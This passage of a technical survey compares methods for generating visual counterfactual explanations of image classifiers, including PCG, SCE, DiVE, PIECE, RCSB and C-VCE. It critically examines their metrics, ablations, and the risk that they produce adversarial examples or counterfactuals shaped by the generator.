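Freiesleben treats it as an empirical question whether a better distance measure would produce fewer adversarial examples. Zaher and colleagues answer that it would. They accept Browne and Swift's point about possible worlds, since on-manifold adversarial examples exist, but argue that distances taken from a robust classifier can separate meaningful changes from deceptive ones.

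### Why robust gradients look meaningful

The gradients of robust classifiers tend to follow visible features, so researchers call them perceptually aligned. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) attribute this alignment to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the classifier's output changes less when an image moves off the manifold than when it moves along it.

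Let r be the length of the part of a gradient perpendicular to the surface, divided by the length of the part along it. The share of the gradient that lies along the surface is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

If the steepest slope off the surface is a tenth of the steepest slope along it, the share is 0.995, so a path that follows the gradient barely leaves the surface at first. The average shares that Bordt and colleagues measured on generated digits correspond to an r of about 3 for an ordinary classifier and about 1.1 for a robust one.

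Robust training should lower r because it penalises steep slopes in every direction, while only slopes along the surface help distinguish real images of different classes. Training can therefore flatten the other slopes without reducing accuracy on real images. Srinivas and Bordt found off-manifold robustness after three kinds of training: penalising large gradients, averaging over random noise, and training on adversarial examples. They also proved that Bayes-optimal classifiers, which make the best possible use of the probabilities in the data, have this robustness.

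This seems to conflict with the argument by Stutz and colleagues that a well-trained classifier's gradient points straight off the surface. The gradient's direction depends on how steep the slope along the surface is. If a classifier is equally certain about all nearby real images, that slope is close to zero, so even a slight slope off the surface largely determines the direction. A classifier whose confidence changes gradually between the classes still has a slope along the surface.

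More robustness isn't always better. Srinivas and Bordt distinguish weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, which differ in accuracy and gradient alignment. Presumably, excessive training also flattens slopes that the classifier needs. Srinivas and Bordt measure alignment by comparing the classifier's gradients with those of generative models, so the correlation they report between alignment and off-manifold robustness does not depend directly on human judgements.

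Their explanation concerns directions off the surface, so it doesn't rule out mistakes on the surface. The classifier that switches at 50 degrees instead of 60 could have a gradient that lies exactly along the circle, and following it would still lead to an on-manifold adversarial example.

### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

The method of Zaher and colleagues, called Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics or PCG, explains ordinary classifiers but borrows a robust one to measure distance. It passes each image through a ResNet-50 network that had undergone robust training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Let h_k(x) be the network's internal features at layer k. The cost of a small change to the image is given by the matrix

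$$G_R(x)=\sum_{k} w_k\,J_{h_k}(x)^{\top}J_{h_k}(x),$$

where J_{h_k} contains the derivatives of those features with respect to the pixels. The weight w_k is one divided by the number of features in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate. In effect, the squared length of a small step is the weighted sum of the squared changes in the robust features. The generator carries this metric back to its latent space.

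PCG represents a path as a sequence of codes z₀, …, z_T, usually with T = 10, and gives it the energy

$$E=\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k\,\bigl\|h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\bigr\|^2.$$

Squaring the step lengths favours short paths with even steps. Two steps of 0.5 give an energy of 0.5, while steps of 0.9 and 0.1 cover the same length but give an energy of 0.82.

The search has two phases. To turn a cat into a dog, the first phase fixes one end of the path at the cat's code and the other at the code of an arbitrary real dog. It starts with a straight line between them, then adjusts the codes in between for 200 steps to lower the energy.

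The second phase lets the dog end of the path move and minimises E plus λ times the classification loss at that end, for 300 steps. The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. Also every 50 steps, the method searches the path for images that the classifier labels "dog" and makes the one closest to the cat the new endpoint. It then inserts new points to restore the path to its full length. The endpoint gradually moves from the arbitrary dog towards the original cat.

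The choice of dog still somewhat affects the counterfactual. When the researchers repeated the search with 15 different dogs for each cat, the average LPIPS distance between the resulting counterfactuals was 21% of the distance between randomly chosen dogs. One search took 3.4 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 1.6 minutes for the plain latent gradient search of Dombrowski and colleagues.

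The main comparison uses AFHQ, a dataset of photographs of cat, dog and wild animal faces. Besides REVISE and the plain latent search, the comparison includes RSGD and RSGD-C, which follow gradients adjusted for a metric. RSGD takes its metric from the pixels, and RSGD-C from the features of the classifier being explained.

| Method | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin | Flip rate | Pixel distance |
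|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98% | 0.73 |
| Plain latent search | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92% | 1.49 |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96% | 1.32 |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94% | 1.45 |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95% | 1.14 |

Robust FID is FID computed with a robust network's features. The semantic margin is the average distance from the counterfactual to the 16 nearest training images outside the target class, minus the average distance to the 16 nearest ones inside it. It is positive if the counterfactual resembles the target class more than the other classes.

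The flip rates are nearly the same, so we can learn little from them about which pictures are adversarial. REVISE has the highest flip rate and the lowest margin. On average, its pictures still resembled other classes more than the class the classifier assigned them, as one would expect of adversarial examples.

REVISE also stays closer to the original than PCG in straight-line pixel distance (0.73 compared with 1.14), and the same holds for human faces and plant leaves. REVISE minimises a pixel distance and PCG minimises distances between robust features, so each does better on a measure close to the one it minimises. The ranking therefore can't establish which distance is right.

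### Does the robust distance keep deception out?

To keep the evaluation separate from the optimisation, Zaher and colleagues say they measured robust distances with an Inception-V3 network instead of the ResNet-50 that guides PCG. But earlier in the same passage, they say the distances came from a robust ResNet-50. If they used that network, they scored PCG by the measure it had minimised. Even if they used Inception-V3, both networks were robustly trained and may make the same mistakes. They also did not ask people to judge whether the images looked like dogs.

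Some of the scores also vary between comparisons. PCG, in what seems to be the same default version, has a semantic margin of 0.74 and a robust FID of 9.1 in one comparison, but 0.42 and 7.1 in another. Either set of figures would still beat the other methods.

PCG also starts from a real member of the target class, while the other methods start only from the original. This alone, regardless of the metric, could bring its results closer to real dogs. The reported ablations vary λ, the robust network and its layers, but none runs the same two phases with an ordinary network's features. The researchers also ran the plain latent search on a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one. Robust FID fell from 39.7 to 16.6, compared with 9.4 for PCG on the ordinary classifier. This large improvement required no path or special metric, but the resulting counterfactuals explain a different classifier.

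The argument for the metric has a more basic problem. The metric defines the length of a step as the amount by which the robust features change, so a step that barely changes those features has almost no length. Zaher and colleagues claim that the metric makes adversarial changes long because robust training suppresses the network's response to them, but under this definition a suppressed response makes them short.

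Suppose the explained classifier flips its label when a + b = 1, where a is a visible change and b is noise. Let the cost be √(a² + (cb)²), where c says how strongly the features respond to noise. The cheapest flips are then as follows:

| Response to noise, c | Visible change a | Noise b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (robust features) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 (features sensitive to noise) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

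With robust features, the smallest change that flips the classifier's prediction is almost entirely noise. If PCG avoids this, it is probably because its generator can't produce most kinds of pixel noise, and because its search starts from a real image of the target class and moves toward the original.

One of the ablations supports this reading. When λ stayed at 0.0001, so that the path energy dominated, only 37% of the endpoints kept the target label. Among the images that kept it under every setting, the average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.05, compared with 0.21 under the usual schedule, and the robust version of LPIPS fell from 0.13 to 0.03. The classifier's label had changed although, by both measures, there was almost no visible change in the images. Some of the original images may have been close to the classifier's boundary, but adversarial examples would give the same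 figures.

The metric does discourage unnecessary visible change, such as a different pose or a different animal. This is consistent with PCG's low LPIPS of 0.24 in the main comparison, where the other methods scored between 0.59 and 0.93. Less visible change makes two pictures easier to compare, but it doesn't ensure that the true label has changed. The second phase cuts the path at the first image that the explained classifier labels a dog, and if the label changes too early, that image may still show a cat.

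A successful robust distance would not refute Browne and Swift. A robust network learns from labels that people supplied, and its features are useful for measuring distance because they carry some of the meaning that people see in pictures. Browne and Swift had asked for hidden features of that kind. The features also come from a different network from the one being explained. If an ordinary classifier recognises dogs partly by a faint texture in the fur, PCG may show a longer muzzle that also flips the label, and the user would not learn about the texture.

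## What can a method do when several answers are valid?

If either darker hair or a beard would change a classifier's label from "blond" to "not blond", a single counterfactual shows only one of these changes. A method can return several different pictures, or it can choose one by a stated rule so that the user at least knows why that picture appeared.

### Searching for several answers at once

An early method for producing a varied set of images is DiVE (Diverse Valuable Explanations), which Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, based on an autoencoder. DiVE looks for several changes to the photograph's code at the same time. Each change ε_i has to flip the label and stay small, and a further penalty discourages changes that point the same way:

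$$\mathcal L_{\text{div}}=\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i^{\top}\varepsilon_j}{\|\varepsilon_i\|\,\|\varepsilon_j\|}\right)^2}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two changes, so the penalty is zero when all the changes are perpendicular to each other. If one number in the code controlled hair and another controlled beards, a change to only the hair would be perpendicular to a change to only the beard. But several numbers may affect a person's smile, so perpendicular changes could give several pictures of much the same smile.

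Rodríguez and colleagues also wanted to avoid what they call trivial counterfactuals. The developer of a smile classifier learns little from seeing that a bigger smile raises its score. DiVE therefore estimates how strongly each number in the code influences the classifier, sorts the numbers into groups, and changes only one group in each counterfactual. The most influential numbers usually control the obvious feature, so counterfactuals that can't change them must flip the label another way. In one example, the classifier detects baldness, and the useful pictures are those in which the man is still bald but the label has changed. These are on-manifold adversarial examples, and they expose a fault in the classifier. However, someone who saw only these pictures might wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use hair.

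### How Smooth Counterfactual Explorer works

Bender and colleagues argue that counterfactuals should give a developer enough information to improve the classifier, which usually takes more than one picture. Methods such as ACE and DiME produce a second picture only when rerun with a different random seed, and it may be almost the same as the first. Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) prevents each new search from repeating an earlier answer.

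Suppose a classifier responds to a person's hat, bow tie and background. If the first search removes the bow tie, SCE locks that change, and the second search has to remove the hat or alter the background instead. The search repeats the step

$$z\leftarrow z-\gamma\,\nabla(\hat f\circ D)(z+\varepsilon),$$

where z is the current image, γ is the step size, ε is random noise and D is the whole sequence of denoising steps in a diffusion model. The gradient passes back through D, which suppresses much of the part that points off the data manifold.

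The function f̂ is a smoothed copy of the classifier being explained. Diffusion does not remove the small irregularities that a classifier's score can have along the manifold, and a search may stop at one of them. Averaging the gradient over many neighbouring images would smooth out these irregularities but take too much computation. Bender and colleagues instead train a second network, f̂, to imitate the classifier on altered training images, including adversarial examples and blends of two pictures. They also give f̂ smoother internal functions.

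After each gradient step, SCE uses RePaint to restore parts of the original photograph, which keeps the edit sparse. ACE does this only once, at the end, which might undo the flip. SCE also blocks changes that resemble its earlier answers, both in latent space and in the pixels. It stops when the original classifier, not the smoothed copy, changes its label. Even a varied set of answers needs a rule for which picture to show first, so SCE groups similar changes across the whole data set and ranks the groups by the size of their average change.

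Smoothing a classifier makes sense if its broad tendencies are more informative than its narrow quirks. It helps when the quirks are accidents of training, but someone looking for rare mistakes on plausible images might want to see the quirks that the smoothed copy leaves out.

### What the scores measure

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME on classifiers for several kinds of images:

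- CelebA portraits, labelled by whether the person is smiling or by whether they are blond.
- CelebA portraits with an added copyright tag in the bottom right corner, which tends to appear together with one of the two smile labels.
- Square, a synthetic data set in which each image shows a square on a plain background. The label depends on the brightness of the square, but the background's brightness is correlated with it, and the classifier learned to use the background.
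- Microscope images of tissue from the Camelyon17 collection. In the training images, all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another.

They first measured the flip rate. Then, as in Bender and Morik's comparison, they checked what share of the flips carried over to a freshly trained copy of the classifier. For the smile classifier with the copyright tag, using a ResNet-18 network, DiME flipped 88.5% of the labels, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over. SCE flipped 94%, and all of those flips carried over.

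The second percentage ignores failed attempts. Multiplying it by the flip rate gives the share of all attempts that changed both networks' labels:

| Classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 97% | 91% | 78% | 75% |
| Blond | 41% | 59% | 39% | 89% |
| Smiling with tag, ResNet-18 | 19% | 11% | 9% | 94% |
| Smiling with tag, vision transformer | 32% | 14% | 8% | 42% |
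| Square | 3% | 9% | 9% | 96% |
| Tissue | 16% | 41% | 47% | 53% |

SCE comes first on every task except ordinary smiles, where it comes last. On that task it flipped only 81% of the labels, and 92.6% of its flips carried over, compared with 98% for ACE. On tissue, all of SCE's flips carried over, but it flipped only 53% of the labels, compared with 93% for DiME, and so gave no answer for nearly half of the images.

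The test may also favour SCE. The network that guides its search and the copy used to evaluate the results are both imitations of the original classifier. A change that works on one imitation may be more likely to work on another than a change found by following the original classifier's gradients. This probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 94% to 11%, but it makes the smaller differences harder to interpret.

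To measure diversity, Bender and colleagues generated two counterfactuals for each photograph and compared their effects on a list of meaningful features, such as CelebA's 40 facial attributes:

$$\text{diversity}=1-\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2).$$

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ list how much each feature changed in the two pictures. The score is 0 if the same features changed in the same proportions in both pictures, and 1 if the changes are perpendicular. Reported scores are multiplied by 100. For smiles, SCE scored 72.9, compared with 42.4 for DiME, 38.8 for FastDiME and 19.2 for ACE. For blond hair, SCE scored 75.5 and DiME, again the next best, scored 51.9.

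A high diversity score doesn't prove that the classifier responds to several features. If one picture darkens the hair, and the other darkens it equally and also removes the glasses, the two lists of changes could be (1, 0) and (1, 1). The diversity would be 29 even if the glasses had no effect on the label. The comparison also didn't include DiVE, so SCE was compared only with methods that rely on random seeds for variety.

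Sparsity compares the largest feature change with the average of the others:

$$\text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\operatorname{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)}.$$

If the largest change is 4 and the others average 1, the score is 0.75. ACE did slightly better than SCE on ordinary smiles (78.9 compared with 76.3), while SCE did much better on the tagged portraits with the ResNet-18 network (72.5 compared with 29.3).

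Another score, the dominant rate, is how often a method changes the dominant feature divided by how often that feature dominates the classifier's decision. A perfectly accurate method would score 100, but Bender and colleagues treat higher scores as better. SCE scored 103.9 on Square, so it changed the dominant feature, the background, slightly more often than it should have.

The last score measures how much the counterfactuals help repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the correct labels reviews them, and the classifier then trains on the corrected data. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that this removes, measured on test images without the misleading correlation. For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the gain is 50%. On the tagged portraits with ResNet-18, SCE's gain was 69.6%, compared with 37.8% for ACE. The difference was smaller on tissue images,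 where SCE's gain was 22% and FastDiME's was 16.3%.

### Which parts of the method matter

Bender and colleagues also removed each part of SCE in turn and ran the rest on Square:

| Version | Flip rate | Flips that carry over | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diffusion projection | 48.5% | 41.4% | 88.8 | 74.8 | 32.8% |
| No sparse edits | 100% | 93.6% | 61.7 | 6.5 | 68.7% |
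| No smoothing | 2% | 50% | 100 | 37.0 | 0% |
| No locks | 98% | 89% | 94.0 | 7.4 | 89.9% |
| Full SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.4% |

Smoothing matters most. Without it, the search almost never flips the label, perhaps because the classifier's score is nearly flat around most images, so the search has no direction to follow. The perfect sparsity in that row is weak evidence because it comes from only a handful of images.

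The locks raise diversity from 7.4 to 95.5, but the gain only from 89.9% to 93.4%. On Square, one good counterfactual per image seems nearly enough to repair the classifier, since the fault lies in a single feature and the first answer often reveals it. The locks might help more for a classifier with several shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it. They also do little without the sparse edits, because a first counterfactual that changes a bit of everything leaves hardly anything different for the second to change.

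### Two answers for "blond"

For the blond classifier, one of SCE's counterfactuals changes the hair colour. The other flips the label by changing features that make the face look more male or female. This second picture suggests that the classifier has also learned who tends to be blond in CelebA and may therefore make mistakes on blond men or dark-haired women, which the first picture alone would not have shown.

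The pair doesn't show how much each feature contributes, and the generator may have changed other details besides the features a viewer notices. Some second answers are also hard to interpret. For one smiling person, SCE covered the smile with heavy make-up in one picture and outlined the face in black in the other, leaving the smile unchanged. The second edit shows something about the classifier, but it is hard to say which feature of ordinary photographs it represents.

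SCE also typically finds only one or two counterfactuals per photograph, but others may exist, because the locks that diversify the search also restrict it. For example, if the first counterfactual darkens the hair, a lock on that part of the picture might prevent SCE from finding that shorter hair would also flip the label.

### Making unusual features normal

*On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) proposes a rule based on how people imagine alternatives. When people hear that a man died in a car crash after taking an unusual route home, they tend to think he might have lived if he had taken his normal one. They change the exceptional event back to what usually happens. The paper's method, PIECE, does the same with the features inside a classifier.

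PIECE first needs a target class. If the classifier got the picture wrong, the target is the correct label. Otherwise, PIECE moves away from the current label and uses the first new one it reaches. It then looks at the features in the network's last layer before the output. Each feature is either silent, with the value 0, or active, with a positive value. PIECE describes how feature i behaves in images that the classifier assigns to the target class by

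$$p(x_i)=(1-\theta_i)\,\delta_0(x_i)+\theta_i\,f_i(x_i),$$

where θ_i is the probability that the feature is active, δ₀ stands for the silent case and f_i is the distribution of its active values. A feature is exceptional if its state or value would have a probability below 5% in the target class. For example, suppose a feature is active in 98% of the images that the classifier calls 8, but silent in the picture at hand. If activating it would also raise the score for "8", PIECE sets it to its expected value for 8s. After adjusting all such features, it searches for a generated image that reproduces them.

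Kenny and Keane tested PIECE on 163 handwritten digits from MNIST and 60 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They measured the classifier's average confidence in the new label over 1,000 runs, with random parts of the network switched off in each. On the digits, PIECE reached 0.99, while four other methods reached between 0.50 and 0.62. But at least two of those methods stop as soon as the label flips, so we would expect them to score near 0.5. PIECE adjusts every exceptional feature and goes much further into the target class.

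A better test used the counterfactual digits to train a simple classifier that compares pixels. When trained on PIECE's digits, the classifier reached 69% of its accuracy with the real training set, compared with at most 44% for the other methods. On CIFAR-10, PIECE's advantage on IM1, the comparison of autoencoder errors, was not statistically significant.

The rule considers one feature at a time, so it assumes that features that are normal separately are also normal together. It can also miss shortcuts. Suppose the target class is "not blond", and a fifth of the people whom the beard-sensitive classifier puts in that class have beards. Being clean-shaven is then normal for the class. PIECE would add a beard to a clean-shaven blond person only if more than 95% of the class had one, so its user would see darker hair but wouldn't learn that the classifier responds to beards.

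### Restricting the edit to a region

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, object to counterfactuals that change everything a little. When an earlier method turned a picture of a jay into one that the classifier labelled "bulbul", another kind of bird, it changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Nobody could tell which change had mattered. Sobieski and colleagues therefore choose a region R in advance and look for an image x that satisfies

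$$\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{y'} f(y'\mid x)=y\quad\text{and}\quad(1-R)\odot x=(1-R)\odot x^*.$$

Here x* is the original, y is the target class, and R is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the second condition requires everything outside the region to stay the same. The method, RCSB, uses a generator trained to fill in missing parts of images and guides it with the classifier's gradient. Many fillings may meet both conditions, and RCSB's result still depends on the random noise it starts from.

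The region can come from a saliency map. Selecting the most important pixels gives scattered dots, so RCSB divides the picture into small squares, adds up the saliency values in each and keeps the squares with the highest totals. In a photograph of a squirrel, this selected the head. A segmentation model can also find an object by name, or the user can draw a region with a brush.

Sobieski and colleagues drew regions on a photograph of a cat and changed the label to "tiger" by giving tiger colouring to either the paws or the snout. They also changed an Arctic fox into a red fox by altering either the ears and muzzle or the paws and stomach. The choice of region therefore decides which explanation the user sees. Trying several regions gives a varied set of explanations, and unlike the pictures in SCE's sets, each one clearly states where the change was allowed.

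Because nothing outside the region has changed, a user can be certain that the change inside it caused the new label, as Sobieski and colleagues write. But the region may contain several changes, such as new colours and a new texture, and its effect can depend on the rest of the picture. A flip also doesn't show that the region was important to the original decision. Sobieski and colleagues randomly paired photographs with irregular masks that covered 10–20% of the picture. Changing the area inside the masks flipped 87.6% of labels between zebras and chestnut horses, and about 97% between cheetahs and cougars and between two breeds of cat. The classifier seems easy to influence from many parts of an image.

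If the region covers only the animal, the picture can't show that the classifier also relies on the background. A region chosen automatically covers whatever the saliency map ranks highest and leaves out weaker shortcuts elsewhere. The result also depends on how the map is made. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) takes its region from the gradients of a preliminary search in latent space. In its comparison of several masking methods, nearly all turned a horse into a zebra by adding stripes, but they put the stripes in different places.

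The generator also limits the possible answers, and researchers disagree about which data to train it on. Sobieski and colleagues warn against using generators such as Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about 5 billion images, when the classifier was trained on about 1 million. The generator may add realistic features that were absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier's response to them may reveal little about what it learned. Sobieski's team therefore trains both models on the same data. Rodríguez and colleagues consider that requirement a limitation and let DiVE's generator learn from other data. Using the same data keeps the pictures closer to what the classifier learned from, but makes them less likely to show how it will respond to something new.

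### Choosing a named concept

A user can also choose what should change instead of where. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, present C-VCE, which adds a concept bottleneck to a diffusion model. This is a layer in which each number stands for a named attribute, such as "smiling" or "young". The user changes "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the model denoises the picture with the new value. To strengthen the edit, C-VCE combines two predictions of the noise:

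$$\hat\varepsilon=(1+w)\,\varepsilon(c')-w\,\varepsilon(\varnothing).$$

The first, ε(c′), uses the attributes the user asked for, and the second, ε(∅), uses those the model detects in the picture. With w = 3, the setting Oueslati and colleagues preferred, the result goes well beyond the first prediction, away from the second. A mask based on a classifier's gradient keeps the rest of the picture close to the original.

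When Oueslati and colleagues added smiles to CelebA portraits, C-VCE flipped 97.9% of the labels, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE that works on compressed images, but it changed the pixels about 31% less on average. Rodríguez and colleagues would presumably call these counterfactuals trivial, since they show only that a smile classifier responds to smiles. The rule is more informative when the user suspects a shortcut and names it, but it can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of or that the model has no concept for.

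Other features can change along with the concept the user names. When the user asks C-VCE to make a woman male, it removes her make-up but keeps her long hair, because some men in CelebA have long hair. If the explained classifier then changes its label, the user may attribute this to the person's sex when the classifier was responding to the make-up. Pan and Bareinboim's care sets also let the user name features, but a causal diagram determines what may change with them, whereas in C-VCE this depends on correlations in the training data.

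The same correlations can prevent an edit. Oueslati and colleagues asked both methods to add beards to women, a rare combination in CelebA. The DVCE version flipped 74.8% of the labels, often with visible defects, while C-VCE flipped 1.3% and left the faces largely unchanged. They consider this an advantage of C-VCE because its pictures stay close to the training data. But if the portrait shows a blond woman, C-VCE would almost never add the beard that would reveal the classifier's shortcut.

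## How can one tell whether the image explains the classifier?

People who smile in photographs often have their mouths open. Suppose a generator was trained on such photographs, and a classifier meant to detect smiles responds only to how far the mouth is open. A counterfactual for "smiling" will probably show a broad smile with an open mouth. The picture is realistic and the label flips, but the user cannot tell from it that the smile itself made no difference.

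The formula for a gradient search in latent space shows how strong this effect can be. Let s be the strength of the smile and m the opening of the mouth, both in standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.8 in the generator's training data. If the generator is linear and fits these data, the matrix JJᵀ that multiplies the classifier's gradient equals the covariance matrix of s and m:

$$JJ^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

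The table gives the resulting edits, scaled so that the largest change is 1:

| What the classifier reads | Gradient (s, m) | Edit (s, m) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mouth opening | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) |
| Only the smile | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| Both equally | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The classifiers in the first two rows have gradients at right angles to each other, but their counterfactuals point in directions only 13 degrees apart. A viewer would hardly notice the difference.

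A simple way to separate the two features is to run the classifier on real photographs of closed-lip smiles and of open mouths without a smile. A generator that can change one feature at a time would also work, but not all generators can do this. In experiments with *Causal-Adapter*, the simplest version of the system gave women male facial features when it added a beard. The full version, which had extra training to keep the attributes separate, produced a bearded woman.

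Insisting on realism can also hide a feature that the classifier does use. Suppose the classifier responds to how open the mouth is, and five times as strongly to a faint stripe at the edge of the picture. If the stripe has a variance of only 0.01 in the generator's training data, compared with 1 for the mouth, the search changes the mouth by 1 for every 0.05 that it changes the stripe. The mouth then accounts for 80% of the change in the score, so the explanation looks sensible even though the classifier depends mainly on the stripe.

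Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that methods with a generator explain one black box with another, and that a highly realistic picture may obscure the evidence the classifier uses. If a change that no disease would cause makes a classifier report a tumour, a person checking the classifier needs to see that change.

### Good scores for doing nothing

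The usual measurements do little to detect either problem. FID compares the features of two sets of images by the formula

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu-\mu'\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2\sqrt{\Sigma\Sigma'}\bigr),$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in the original photographs, and μ′ and Σ′ are those in the counterfactuals. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect score of 0. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* describes a partial remedy called sFID, which splits the pairs into two halves and compares the edited images in each half with the originals in the other. An image then gains nothing from resembling its own original. But unedited photographs would still score about as well as any method could, because both halves consist of real photographs.

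Measures of closeness such as LPIPS also give a perfect score for doing nothing. The flip rate does not, but it rewards adversarial noise. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains deepfake detectors, treats intermediate values of FID and LPIPS as best, since zero means no edit and a very high value means a ruined image. Any method can trade one score for another by editing more or less strongly, so the paper varies each method's edit strength and compares curves of FID against COUT. As Zaher and colleagues use it, COUT rewards small, concentrated changes that raise the classifier's confidence in the target class. Comparing curves is fairer than comparing single settings, although an invisible attack might still do well.

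Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, give an extreme example of misleading scores. They compared their method, Mirror-CFE, with several others on pairs of similar handwritten digits. They also blurred each counterfactual and ran the classifier again to detect adversarial noise.

| Method | FID | Average pixel change | Flip rate | Target label after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
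| REVISE | 1.96 | 0.08 | 2% | 15% |
| CEM, a search with an autoencoder | 2.71 | 0.32 | 3% | 16% |
| PGD, a standard adversarial attack | 15.62 | 0.42 | 100% | 74% |
| C3LT, a search with a generator | 8.95 | 0.17 | 100% | 79% |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 3.25 | 0.16 | 100% | 99% |

REVISE had the best FID and the smallest pixel change, but it almost never flipped the label. It probably scored well because it changed the images too little to flip the label. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may explain such good scores, but that seems unlikely here because adversarial examples would have flipped the label. REVISE flipped every label in the CelebA comparison by Lenkiewicz and colleagues, so its settings may partly explain why it failed to do so here.

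The blur test can fail to detect adversarial images. On microscope images of blood cells, 99% of the PGD images kept the target label after blurring. Mirror-CFE also scored 99% on the blood cells and on pictures of clothing, but Chowdhury and colleagues themselves describe most of the examples they show from just past the boundary in these two collections as adversarial.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) defines fidelity by three conditions. The counterfactual must be realistic, the classifier must also give the new label to plausible images very close to it, and the change must follow the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. In the smile example, the last condition would reveal the generator's influence, because the edit (0.8, 1) has a cosine of only 0.78 with the mouth classifier's gradient (0, 1), while opening the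 mouth alone would give a cosine of 1.

According to the paper, nobody can check these conditions directly for real images, so it uses substitutes, such as the test with a retrained copy of the classifier. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* similarly compares the predictions of a second network with those of the first. These tests detect noise, but the picture with the broad smile would also pass the test with a retrained mouth classifier, because the mouth is open. Researchers can check for unnecessary changes more directly when they know what the classifier uses, as Bender and colleagues did by planting copyright tags.

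### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

To test the smile and the mouth separately, a user needs a generator that changes only what the user asks for. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, propose three tests. They designed them for causal questions, such as how a person would have looked with glasses, rather than for explaining classifiers, but the tests do measure whether an edit does what it should. Let F(x, a, a*) be the picture a model makes from image x when the image's features change from a to a*.

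- Composition: when the user asks for no change, the picture should stay the same. The error is the distance between x and F(x, a, a).
- Effectiveness: after a requested change, the picture should have the requested feature. A separate program reads the feature from the new picture.
- Reversibility: undoing a change should restore the original. The error is the distance between x and F(F(x, a, a*), a*, a).

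The researchers tried the tests on handwritten digits in random colours, where the task was to change the digit:

| Model | Composition error | Correct digit after the change | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Ignores the original and draws a new digit | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

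A model that returns every image unchanged gets a perfect score on two of the three tests. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the tests can identify the best model only if one model wins on all three. Repeating a test can also reveal damage that builds up gradually. After ten requests to change nothing, the autoencoder's composition error had grown to 17.36, which means the picture had almost become a random digit.

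Monteiro and colleagues then made colour depend on the digit, much as an open mouth goes with a smile, by giving each digit its own narrow range of hues in the training data. When they used the autoencoder to change only the digit, the average error in hue was 10.7% of the scale, compared with 1.3% when colour and digit were unrelated. Resampling the training images to make the two as independent as possible lowered the error only to 6.4%, because many combinations never occurred. When 1% of the digits had a random hue, resampling lowered the error to 2.3%. A few closed-lip smiles in a collection of portraits might therefore help a generator a great deal, if training gives them enough weight.

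The program that checks effectiveness can have the same bias as the generator. A smile detector that relies on the mouth would accept any picture with an open mouth as a smile. On the coloured digits, a program trained on the biased data with 1% random hues classified 90.7% of the digits correctly, while one trained on unbiased data classified 99.2% correctly. Resampling raised the lower figure to 96.7%. The ranking of the models changed only slightly, with or without resampling.

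Monteiro and colleagues also found a trade-off between composition and effectiveness on CelebA-HQ portraits. Their model stored each face in 42 groups of hidden numbers. When it kept all 42 while changing the smile, the composition error was 3.7 and effectiveness was 0.85 out of 1. When it kept only 8, effectiveness rose to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9.

More recent models have reduced the errors considerably. *Causal-Adapter* reports these results on CelebA, where the scores for the four attributes combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 100:

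| Model | Age | Sex | Beard | Baldness | Composition error (LPIPS) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 65.4 | 94.9 | 44.1 | 61.1 | 0.122 | 35.7 |
| GAN | 41.3 | 98.2 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 0.276 | 27.9 |
| Causal-Adapter | 58.5 | 99.9 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 0.017 | 8.2 |

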